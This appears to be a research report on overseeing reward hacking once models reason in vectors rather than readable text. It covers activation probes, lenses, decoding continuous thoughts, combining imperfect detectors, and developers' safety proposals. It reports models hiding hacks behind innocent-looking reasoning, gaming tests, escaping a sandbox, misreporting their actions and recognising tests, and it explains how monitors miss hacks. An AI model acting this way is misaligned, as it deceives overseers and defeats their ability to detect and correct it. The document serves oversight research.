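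The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to hack. Linear probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens still had high recall after the text monitor had failed. Hacking also made the activations during the reasoning less closely related to those during the answer, so a probe trained on one part of an attempt may not work on the other.

This is the most relevant probe result for obfuscated reasoning because it distinguishes information in the text from information in the activations. But high recall means little without a false-positive rate. MBPP is better than Largest Island for measuring that rate, because Largest Island has no honest successes to test the probe on.

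In both environments the models still wrote a chain of thought, and the probes read vectors computed while the models were writing it. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning would produce no chain-of-thought tokens for the probes to read. The penalty in training also came from the text monitor, not the probe. Training pressure can degrade activation monitors too, so these results don't show how well a probe would work if the penalty were based on it.

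### Where the labels come from

Training a probe to detect hacks requires labeled examples, and the most convenient source is a reasoning monitor. The developer runs the monitor over thousands of attempts and trains the probe to predict its verdicts from the activations. If the reasoning text disappears, so does this source of labels, and the developer may lose the monitor and the means of training its replacement at the same time.

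Using an action monitor to label the training data causes a different problem. In the invented run, the monitor flags 300 of the 500 hacks, along with 95 clean attempts, and labels the other 200 hacks as clean. The missed hacks are likely to be the ones that look most like ordinary programming, so the probe learns to clear the hacks that the overseer most needs it to catch.

The faulty labels also distort the evaluation. Suppose the developer scores two probes against the action monitor's verdicts:

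| Probe | Measured recall | Measured precision | Real recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the action monitor exactly | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Catches every real hack with no false alarms | 76% | 60% | 100% |

The perfect probe looks much worse because the evaluation counts the 200 extra hacks the probe finds as false alarms and the monitor's 95 false alarms as hacks the probe missed. Anyone judging a claim about a probe should therefore ask where the test labels came from, as well as the training labels.

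One way to avoid monitors in training is to label activations by the model that produced them. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. They fine-tuned a control version of each model on ordinary instruction-following examples and a hack version on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit how they are graded. They then labeled every activation from the hack version as a hack and every activation from the control version as clean.

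Their probe first passes the activations through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, here about 8,000. These features often correspond to concepts a person can recognise. The researchers trained one autoencoder for each of the last four layers, compressed the features, and trained a linear classifier on them. They then averaged the predicted probability of a hack over all tokens and all four layers, and flagged the response if the average was at least 0.5.

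To test the monitor, they fine-tuned four more versions of each model on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. They hadn't trained the monitor on activations from any of these versions. The table shows the monitor's F1 scores when the models answered without writing out any reasoning. The scores treat GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers as correct.

| Share of hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
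|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

It is hard to infer recall on real hacks from these scores. The perfect results for the control versions presumably mean that neither the monitor nor GPT-4o flagged any answers as hacks. If 90% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.95. Most scores for the heavily hacking versions are lower than that, so without the actual hacking rates, these scores are weak evidence that the monitor can tell hacks from other answers.

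The probe may also have learned to separate the two versions by topic or style rather than hacking, because the two datasets differ in those ways as well as in honesty. Wilhelm and colleagues found that the average hack score rose with the share of hacking examples, most steadily in Falcon and Llama, but a probe that had only learned to recognise the dataset's style could produce the same pattern.

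They also argue that activations can reveal a hack when the output still looks harmless. That may be true, but these F1 scores can't show it, because if the probe flagged a hack that GPT-4o missed, it would count as a false alarm.

In their results, the timing of high hack scores differed between models. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the score in Llama was highest near the beginning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, the pattern depended on the mixture of training examples. Reusing a probe with a fixed rule such as "check the first 100 tokens" would therefore work on one model and fail on another.

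With labels based on files and hidden tests, such as those of Jiang and colleagues, the hacks and the clean attempts come from the same model, which avoids confusing a hack with a particular model's style. These labels also remain available if the model stops writing its reasoning. But they don't show why the agent acted as it did, and a hack that the files don't reveal gets the wrong label.

Planted loopholes are probably the best substitute for a reasoning monitor. A program records whether an attempt used the planted flaw, so the label is correct even when the code looks innocent. The method works equally well whether the model reasons in text, in loops or in continuous thoughts. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* used such environments, and the planted hacks of Roth and colleagues could also supply labels.

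The developer can plant only known flaws, and a probe trained on only one is likely to be narrow. A better design would plant flaws of several kinds, train the probe on all but one kind, test it on the kind left out, and repeat this for each kind. If recall fell sharply on the kinds left out, the overseer would know not to rely on the probe for undiscovered hacks. Jiang and colleagues tested new problems and prompts, and Wilhelm and colleagues tested new mixtures of the same data, but neither study held out a kind of hack, so their results don't show whether a probe can detect kinds it wasn't trained on.

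A probe meant to detect intent may only learn to recognise the word "skip" if it is trained to tell skipped tests from repaired code. A developer could add tasks in which the instructions ask the agent to skip the tests for an unfinished feature. The same edit would then be a hack in some attempts and legitimate in others, so the probe could not distinguish them by the edit alone. But the instructions would also differ, and the probe might learn to detect that difference instead, so the developer would have to vary their wording.

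### Translating activations into words

A probe detects only the property that its training examples were labeled for. An overseer who wants to look for hacks without specifying them in advance can try to translate the model's activations into words.

The simplest method is the *logit lens*. A transformer ends with a matrix U, called the *unembedding*, that converts the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector h from an earlier layer:

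token probabilities = softmax(U · norm(h)).

Here norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens roughly describe the vector. If an agent were looking at a broken test and the top tokens were "skip" and "bypass", the overseer would have reason to investigate.

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent information the same way as the last one. This is roughly true of late layers but much less so of early ones. The *tuned lens* is meant to correct the mismatch with a separate adjustment for each layer, trained so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses it to look for facts that a model needs but doesn't state. To name the birthplace of a film's director, for example, a model first has to identify the director, and the tuned lens might show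 the director's name before the model writes anything.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method called the *Jacobian lens*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to a vector would change the last layer's vectors at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 varied texts to get a matrix J for each layer. The formula is then

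token probabilities = softmax(U · norm(J · h)).

Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens. The averaging matters because the aim is to find what a vector generally makes the model likely to write, now or later, not just the next word in one particular text. Gurnee and colleagues found the tuned lens less useful for this purpose. It is trained to match the model's output, so it tends to "skip ahead" to the answer and miss the steps in between.

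The researchers tested the Jacobian lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. The model wrote only the sentence, with none of the calculation. At one word in the middle of the sentence, the lens returned "arithmetic" in the early layers, then "nine", the intermediate step, and later "seven", the result.

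Some of the examples are close to reward hacking. The lens returned "reward" and "bias" in a model Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another disposed to write malicious code. When a model was taking a safety test, the lens sometimes returned "fake" or "fictional". This could be useful in tests of no-CoT capability, where there is no written reasoning to check for mentions of being tested.

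Anthropic had built the flaws into the first two models, so the researchers had some idea which words to look for. An overseer looking for an unknown hack would have to search far more words. Reading 25 layers at each of 1,000 tokens produces 25,000 lists of words, and "trick" or "bias" will also appear in honest work on card games and statistics. The overseer would need a second monitor to read the lists, and someone would have to measure that monitor's recall and false-positive rate.

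The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although extensions exist for longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens finds to the small part of human mental activity that people can describe and deliberately control. Most of the model's processing lies outside what the lens finds, and the component of the activations that the lens describes never accounted for more than 10% of their variance.

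A model can use information that doesn't show up in the lens. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. It appeared only if the model was asked when the events took place. Similarly, if training has turned a hack into a habit, the model might favour whatever the grader scores too highly without any word such as "grader" or "reward" appearing in the lens.

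Models also have some control over what the lens shows, though so far that control is imperfect. When researchers told models to think about something while copying a text, the word for it often appeared in the lens. When they told models to ignore it, the word appeared less often, but still more often than if they hadn't mentioned it.

A more ambitious approach is to train a language model to take activations as input and describe them in sentences. An overseer could then ask, "Does the agent intend to change the tests?" and get an answer in plain English. But training such a model requires activations paired with correct descriptions, which are easy to produce for facts stated in a text but very hard for hidden plans, so this approach has the label problem too. It also makes mistakes harder to notice, because the describing model can produce a fluent sentence even when it is wrong.

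### Checking a translation

Suppose an agent is fixing a broken repository and a lens returns "skip", "tests" and "pass". The agent may be planning to skip the tests, or it may have just read a comment about skipped tests, or it may be considering the idea in order to reject it. A model that describes the activations could add another error by guessing from the context what a hacking agent would probably be thinking.

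Generous criteria make such mistakes more likely. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* counts an unstated fact as present if its first token is among the top 100 at any layer, at either of two positions in the text. With that many opportunities, some words will qualify by chance. A sensible first check is to search for unrelated words the same way and see how often they qualify.

A stronger check is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the translation predicts. Each word in the Jacobian lens corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words by swapping how far an activation points in each direction. If V is a matrix with the two directions as its columns and c holds the activation's two coordinates along them, the new activation is

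h′ = h + V · (swap(c) − c).

If the coordinates are 5 for "soccer" and 1 for "rugby", swapping them makes them 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activation the same. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens returned "Soccer" just before the answer, and the model named soccer. After the swap, it named rugby. In tests on 14 categories, swaps like this moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

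This is good evidence that the activation affected the answer, but it is a fairly easy test. The lens finds directions by their effect on the model's words, so changing one of them should change what the model writes. For a suspected hack, the overseer should look for an effect on the work itself:

1. Decode the activations before the agent edits anything, and write down the suspected plan, such as skipping the tests.
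2. Predict what should happen without that plan. The agent should try to repair the code, or fail, but not skip the tests.
3. Remove the "skip" direction, or swap it for "repair", and let the agent continue from the same point. Repeat this many times, because the agent's choices vary.
4. Make changes of the same size in unrelated directions. If these also stop the hack, the intervention may simply have disrupted the agent.
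5. Check that the agent can still skip tests when the instructions call for it. If it can't, the intervention may have removed the word or the skill rather than the plan.

If the rate of hacking falls only when the overseer removes the suspected plan, the translation is probably right. If removing the plan changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may store the same information elsewhere or recompute it in a later layer.

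Gurnee and colleagues encountered this second possibility. They split the representation of a concept into the part that their lens describes and the remainder. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 5% of trials, and this effect disappeared when they stopped later layers from rebuilding the concept in the part the lens describes. To stop the rebuilding, they had to hold the relevant values fixed at every token and every layer. An overseer who removed "skip" from a single layer might therefore see the hack go ahead and wrongly conclude that the translation was false.

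### Decoding models that reason in vectors

The experiments with Claude show that a lens can recover unwritten reasoning steps within a single pass through an ordinary transformer. For models built to reason in vectors, researchers have mostly decoded the reasoning on arithmetic and logic problems.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, which both feed vectors, called continuous thoughts, back into the model in place of tokens. They used each method to train small models, based on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, to use six continuous thoughts. They first cut the reasoning short by inserting its end marker early, much as the effort test does with written reasoning. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any continuous thoughts.

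This casts doubt on Hao and colleagues' explanation for Coconut's success, that one continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer either with or without continuous thoughts, the two modes did almost equally well on the puzzles, so Coconut's advantage seems to have come from the training examples. Cutting off continuous thoughts may also be an unreliable way to detect hacks, because honest answers here came just as early as a hack would.

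The continuous thoughts did matter on school maths problems, so the researchers decoded them with the logit lens. In one problem, Carmen does 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to find the total time. In a Coconut model, the top token was "30" for one vector, "40" for a later one and "70" for the last. These are the two intermediate results and the answer, in the right order.

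The researchers then searched automatically for complete solutions among the top ten tokens for each vector. The search could also use numbers from the question.

| What the search looked for | Share of problems where it was found |
|---|---|
| A correct solution, when the model answered correctly | 65–93% |
| A correct solution, when the model answered wrongly | 24–36% |
| The best match among five solutions to other problems | 2–8% |

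The chance baseline in the last row is low enough to show that the search wasn't just finding patterns in noise. But the search depended heavily on the numbers in the question. Without them, it found a solution in 65% of correct answers for the GPT-2 version of Coconut and only 8–17% for the other three models, which mostly stored results rather than the numbers used to compute them. The vectors also rarely showed whether the model was adding or multiplying.

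An overseer won't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to decode the reasoning without it. They took the top number for each vector, listed the calculations that could have produced it, and tested each candidate by changing a number in the question. If Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, a vector that holds the result of 10 × 3 should change from 30 to 40. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they found a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. These rates were up to 49 percentage points lower for the larger Coconut model.

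Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that these tests don't prove that the model used the decoded steps, because the tests change the question and not the vectors. They also point out that Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps. A model that learned to reason in vectors during pretraining might be much harder to decode.

Longer chains of reasoning may also be harder to decode. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, applied the logit lens to a CODI model on a task where each calculation uses the result of the previous one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Liang and Pan found the intermediate results for problems with fewer than three steps. A hack that needs hidden planning would probably take more steps than that.

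Decoding has worked less well on Huginn, the looped model. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested Huginn on sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, with 16 loops per token and no written working. If the model worked step by step, the 6 should become prominent in an early loop and the 7 in a later one. In the 67 suitable questions that Huginn answered correctly, both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer usually ranked above the intermediate result from the start. The two often swapped places around the sixth loop. This could mean that the model was revising its answer, but the paper didn't establish that.

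They also found that the translation depended on the decoder. They read each vector once with the logit lens and once by passing it through Huginn's two closing layers. For one vector from the last layer of the loop, the logit lens returned words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the closing layers returned the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. For the first layer of the loop, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the closing layers returned "answer" and "clarification". Those two words sound like a reasonable description of a model working on a question, so an overseer who used only the closing layers might not realise how much that decoder had missed.

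A probe for a looped model would face the same difficulty, because it would have to read the right layer in the right loop. Storing every layer's vector for 1,000 tokens with Huginn at 32 loops would take about 1.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so collecting thousands of training examples would require choosing in advance which layers to store.

The contrast with Coconut fits Dilgren and Wiegreffe's warning, since Huginn learned to use its loops during pretraining rather than by imitating written steps. But Huginn is only one model, and it answered only 19% of these arithmetic questions correctly. The researchers acknowledge that better tools might find reasoning theirs missed.

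*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses probes to find directions in the vectors that make up continuous thoughts, then adjusts the vectors along those directions while the model is working. The paper reports that this improves the model's reasoning without retraining, which suggests that the vectors affect the answer. To confirm a particular translation, an overseer would need a more specific result, such as Carmen's total rising by exactly 10 when the overseer changes a vector from "30" to "40".

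The same approach could be tried on a simple reward hack in a Coconut model, though this is untested. Suppose the developer hides the answer to each maths problem in its ID number, as Wang and colleagues did, and rewards the model for correct answers. An honest solution to Carmen's problem should still pass through 30 and 40. A model that copied the leaked answer might show 70 in its first vector and never show 30 or 40. Missing steps wouldn't prove that the model had cheated, because some models don't show their intermediate results clearly even when they answer honestly. The developer could then change the ID number to 52. If the decoded number and the answer both changed to 52, the model was copying. Replacing the 52 in the vector with another number would show whether the answer depended on the number in the vector.

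## Judging whether a training run can still be overseen

A developer has to decide whether to start or continue a training run before anyone knows how well probes and lenses work on a large model that reasons in vectors. The decision depends on how many hacks the available detectors would miss and how good the evidence for that estimate is. An internal or external reviewer can ask for both the estimate and the evidence.

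### What a reviewer should ask for

Five questions cover most of the ground:

1. How many hacks does the same monitor catch with the reasoning text and without it? The reviewer needs recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold the team will use, and the number of hacks behind each figure.
2. How much hidden serial depth does the model have? The figure should come with its counting rule, a list of the intermediate steps the developer treated as readable, and the deepest setting at which the model still works well.
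3. What can the model do without writing any reasoning? Maths scores are a start, but it is more relevant to know how often the model exploits planted flaws in code with its reasoning turned off.
4. Which planted hacks did each detector catch? The reviewer needs the record for each attempt as well as overall recall, and at least one kind of hack should be absent from every detector's training data.
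5. Does any detector's verdict feed the reward?

If a detector's verdict feeds the reward, its measured recall may not last, because training favours behaviour the detector misses. The reviewer should check what each grader receives as input as well as its purpose, because giving a grader the whole transcript is enough to cause this problem. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the graders in the accidental cases OpenAI disclosed were language models that read transcripts and produced scores that informed the reward.

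Using an action monitor in the reward keeps the reasoning text out of the reward, but it makes the monitor less useful for oversight. Suppose the monitor catches 300 of 500 hacks and the penalty eliminates all 300. The monitor catches none of the remaining 200, and training keeps rewarding them. The developer therefore needs a second action monitor that is not used in the reward.

Hidden depth and no-CoT capability help a reviewer judge how long a good catch rate will last, though they don't measure the catch rate itself. If the model exploits most of the planted flaws with its reasoning turned off, a reasoning monitor's high recall probably depends on the model mentioning hacks it could carry out without writing about them, and it may stop mentioning them after further training.

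Labelled hacks take a lot of work to produce, so a reviewer might also want measures that are easy to track between full tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two that any capable language model can be prompted to score. *Legibility* is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. A sudden drop in either would be a reason to rerun the full comparison. Neither can replace recall, because an agent can write a clear and complete account of a repair and leave out its plan to skip the tests.

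### Combining two imperfect detectors

Suppose the reasoning text is gone, and the overseer of the 10,000-attempt run has an action monitor that catches 60% of reward hacks and a probe that catches 70% (an invented figure). Each wrongly flags 1% of clean attempts, and the team checks every attempt that either one flags.

The action monitor misses 40% of the 500 hacks and the probe misses 30%. If their errors are *independent*, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the hacks, or 60. If the action monitor instead misses every hack that the probe misses, both miss 150, as many as the probe misses alone.

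Using two detectors also increases false alarms. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a clean attempt is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, which is about 189 of the 9,500 clean attempts.

| Detectors | Hacks missed | Clean attempts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor | 25 | 95 | 83% |
| Action monitor alone | 200 | 95 | 76% |
| Action monitor and probe, independent misses | 60 | 189 | 70% |
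| Action monitor and probe, complete overlap in misses | 150 | 189 | 65% |

Adding the probe to the action monitor catches between 50 and 140 more hacks. That range is too wide to base a decision on, and the two recall figures can't narrow it.

The action monitor and the probe will probably miss some of the same hacks. A probe trained on the monitor's verdicts learns to repeat its mistakes. Even if neither detector is trained on the other, their misses can overlap because some hacks are harder for any detector to catch. Suppose that half of 500 hacks are blatant and half are subtle. The monitor catches 90% of the blatant hacks and 30% of the subtle ones, and the probe catches 95% and 45%. Their overall recall is 60% and 70%, and their errors are independent within each half. About 97 hacks escape both detectors, 1 blatant and 96 subtle, compared with 60 if their errors were independent across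 all 500.

The result also depends on how the developer connects the detectors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that runs activation classifiers on every token the model produces and sends potential concerns to automated investigators, which examine the tool use and any available reasoning. If investigators see only what a probe sends them, the system catches a hack only when both detectors flag it. With the invented figures and independent errors, it would catch 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the hacks and miss 290, though it would raise only about one false alarm. A developer who builds a system in stages therefore has to set the first threshold low enough to send nearly all hacks to the next stage, which means running more investigations. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing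 cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that the system had by October 2026: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, the system flagged a live escape to the internet within 15 minutes.

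These results are useful, but they concern escapes, which leave network traffic and happen at a definite time. Special-casing a test inside the agent's own repository is less conspicuous. Replaying a known incident also can't measure recall, because it is a single case and the developer already knew what to look for.

### Measuring the overlap

An overseer might hope to estimate the overlap from the run itself, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some, catch a second sample, and see how many in it already have a mark. If one detector finds n₁ real hacks, the other finds n₂, and both find m of the same ones, the estimated total is

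N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

The formula assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, which is what the overseer is trying to check. In a run with 500 hacks, the action monitor finds 300 and the probe finds 350. If their errors are independent, both detectors find 210 of the same hacks, and the formula gives the correct total, 300 × 350 / 210 = 500. If the probe finds every hack that the monitor finds, the overlap is 300 and the formula gives 350. The detectors have found 350 hacks between them, so the overseer would conclude that they had missed none, when they had missed 150.

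Planted hacks avoid this problem, because a program records every use of a planted flaw, including those that neither detector flags. Suppose the agent uses planted flaws 200 times, with these results:

| | Probe catches | Probe misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action monitor catches | 104 | 16 | 120 |
| Action monitor misses | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The recall figures are again 60% and 70%. If the misses were independent, both would be expected to miss 24 of the 200 planted hacks, but both miss 44, or 22%. At that rate, both would miss about 110 of the 500 hacks in the run. Chance alone puts the range at roughly 80 to 140, so even 200 planted hacks give a fairly loose estimate. If most of the 200 used the same trick, the real uncertainty would be much greater.

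Which hacks the developer plants matters even more than how many. If the developer planted only the blatant kind from the earlier example, 0.5% of them would get past both detectors. The overseer would then expect to miss two or three of the 500 hacks in the run, but would actually miss about 98. The developer should therefore include some flaws whose exploits look like ordinary programming, and report the overlap separately for each kind.

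A model might also recognise a planted flaw as a test and leave it alone. OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds for blocking a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Korbak and colleagues worry that most of the risk may come from a model that is trying to evade its monitor, and they suggest having a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, try to get past the safety measures. Planted-hack results from an agent that isn't trying to hide are therefore closer to a best case.

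### Four ways to respond to a gap

Suppose the review shows that the action monitor and the probe would miss 110 hacks, compared with 25 missed by the reasoning monitor. The developer could keep the model's reasoning in text, cap its hidden depth, wait for better detectors, or reduce the number of hacks so that missing some matters less.

The case for keeping the reasoning in text is that a monitor reading it has already found hacks in a real frontier training run, including ones it hadn't been told about. In return, the developer accepts longer outputs and gives up any savings from looping or continuous thoughts, though the saving from looping looks modest so far. But readable text isn't always informative. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that developers might have to intervene in training to keep the text monitorable, or train a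 second model to translate it. They would also need to establish that the model can't cause a catastrophe with what it can do in a single pass.

Before training starts, a developer, or a regulator with access to the design, can check whether a model stays under a cap on hidden depth. Such a cap would rule out a model that strings together thousands of continuous thoughts, but it is weak protection against smaller losses of monitorability. If Pachocki's statement about Astra is accurate, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra, even though its monitorability fell substantially. A cap makes sense as an outer limit, but a developer who stays under it still has to show that the monitors work.

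The developer could instead allow latent reasoning only once a replacement detector matches the old one. This bases permission on whether the overseer can still detect hacks, and it gives companies that want latent reasoning a reason to pay for better detectors. Matching could mean, for example, 95% recall on the same set of planted hacks with no more false alarms. The test needs a reasonable number of hacks, because a detector whose true recall was only 90% would still catch at least 95 out of 100 about 6% of the time. The developer also has to train a model with latent reasoning before testing the detector on it, so the first tests would have to use small models in well-sealed environments, and their results might not carry over to large ones. Developers who want this option later should save labelled hacking attempts now, while a reasoning monitor can still help to label them.

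Better graders and alignment training (training a model to act as its developers intend) can reduce the number of hacks however the model reasons. In the example, with detectors that together miss 22% of hacks, the total would have to fall from 500 to about 114 to bring the number missed back to 25. With the action monitor alone, the total would have to fall to about 62. That may be possible, since repairing a single widespread flaw can remove many hacks at once. But the developer still needs a detector to find out whether hacking has fallen or only become harder to see.

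Alignment training doesn't reliably improve from one model to the next. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also acknowledges that alignment is less certain during training, so the company depends more on sandboxing and monitoring at that stage. Because reward hacking arises during training, alignment alone is a poor safeguard against it.

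Of these options, requiring a replacement for text monitoring to match its performance is the most defensible rule for latent reasoning, because only this rule directly tests how many hacks go undetected. But if the rule covers only latent reasoning, it would never apply to an ordinary model whose text gradually becomes less informative. To cover that case, a developer would have to repeat the comparison for every new model, whatever its architecture.

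### The objection that text was already unreliable

A critic could reply that written reasoning was never a reliable signal. Models often failed to mention the hints they used, one agent learned to hide its hacks under a penalty on its written reasoning, and some habits may never involve a plan that a model could write down. On this view, moving to latent reasoning loses little, and it is unfair to hold a replacement signal to a standard that written reasoning doesn't meet.

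Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought is an incomplete representation of a model's reasoning, but write that it can still be valuable as an additional layer of safety. The recall figures support this view. If the reasoning monitor's recall fell from 95% to 75%, it would still catch 375 hacks, compared with 300 for the action monitor, and any of the extra 75 could expose a flaw worth repairing.

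The critic is right that a clean transcript proves little, and Korbak and colleagues themselves warn against a false sense of security. A lack of flags is therefore not proof of a clean run, but flags can still help find broken environments.

The point about fairness also has some force, because a replacement should have to match what the text actually contributes, which may now be less than 95%. But if each new detector only has to match the most recent model's text, the standard drops whenever the text gets worse, and small declines could add up to a large one that nobody approved. Tying the standard to the results for one named earlier model would prevent this.

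### What researchers and developers have proposed

In July 2025, before most of the decline, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers publish monitorability results in system cards and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, a developer might reconsider an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and record the decision in the system card if it deploys the model anyway. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. It might also accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning greatly improved the model's alignment.

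They proposed no minimum score because they thought it unclear how much monitorability is enough. They were also wary of firm promises to preserve the chain of thought as it is, because such promises could rule out better safety methods. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, though all its authors wrote as individuals. OpenAI did publish Astra's lower scores, but it has been less open about the architecture.

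OpenAI went further in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use, though OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star". Several of its guidelines bear directly on reward hacking:

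- Developers should use AI agents and manual review to find and repair flawed training environments, and adjust graders to penalise hacks.
- Automated graders shouldn't see the chain of thought.
- Monitoring should have high recall, and a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

The procedure around these rules is fairly strict. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the argument triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

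This would give a reviewer a place to raise the five questions and someone with the authority to act on the answers. However, 卜 describes the high-recall requirement as covering known types of misbehaviour, whereas reasoning monitors were best at finding hacks nobody knew about. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. thezvi calls them a good list to aspire to but wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even when something stops it. That change would also help with reward hacking, since failed attempts at tampering show what an agent is trying to do before any attempt earns a reward.

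Outsiders are starting to check some of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It will examine four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but not findings that are only unfavourable. Subversion isn't the same as reward hacking, but a test of whether monitors can detect hidden intent is relevant to both. thezvi points out that the arrangement gives assessors less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

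In an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November, Pachocki called for industry-wide limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He reports that *log-perplexity*, the logarithm of the perplexity defined earlier, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8, measured on text the models hadn't trained on. He expects that between 0.70 and 0.68, models will gain new capabilities he can't predict and the main methods of checking their alignment will decline further.

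Perplexity is worth watching because OpenAI found that better pretraining increases what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. But it leaves out a lot. Pachocki notes that it doesn't reflect gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, that companies measure it on different data, and that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although reasoning models appeared in between. A limit on perplexity would also have missed the rise in Astra's controllability, much of which happened during reinforcement learning.

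Defining the milestone takes as much work as defining the limit. Pachocki doesn't specify how a developer would prove that it had a successor to reasoning monitors. The developer could use the comparison on planted hacks, with the required recall, false-positive rate and kinds of hack agreed in advance.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the criteria for the first threshold focus on monitorability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. It also notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures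 because they come from its internal code.

Microsoft has agreed to publish its pretraining progress. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Other companies would need a shared dataset and a unit such as bits per byte, which measures prediction error relative to the length of the raw text. Publishing a figure is also a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop training at a given figure.

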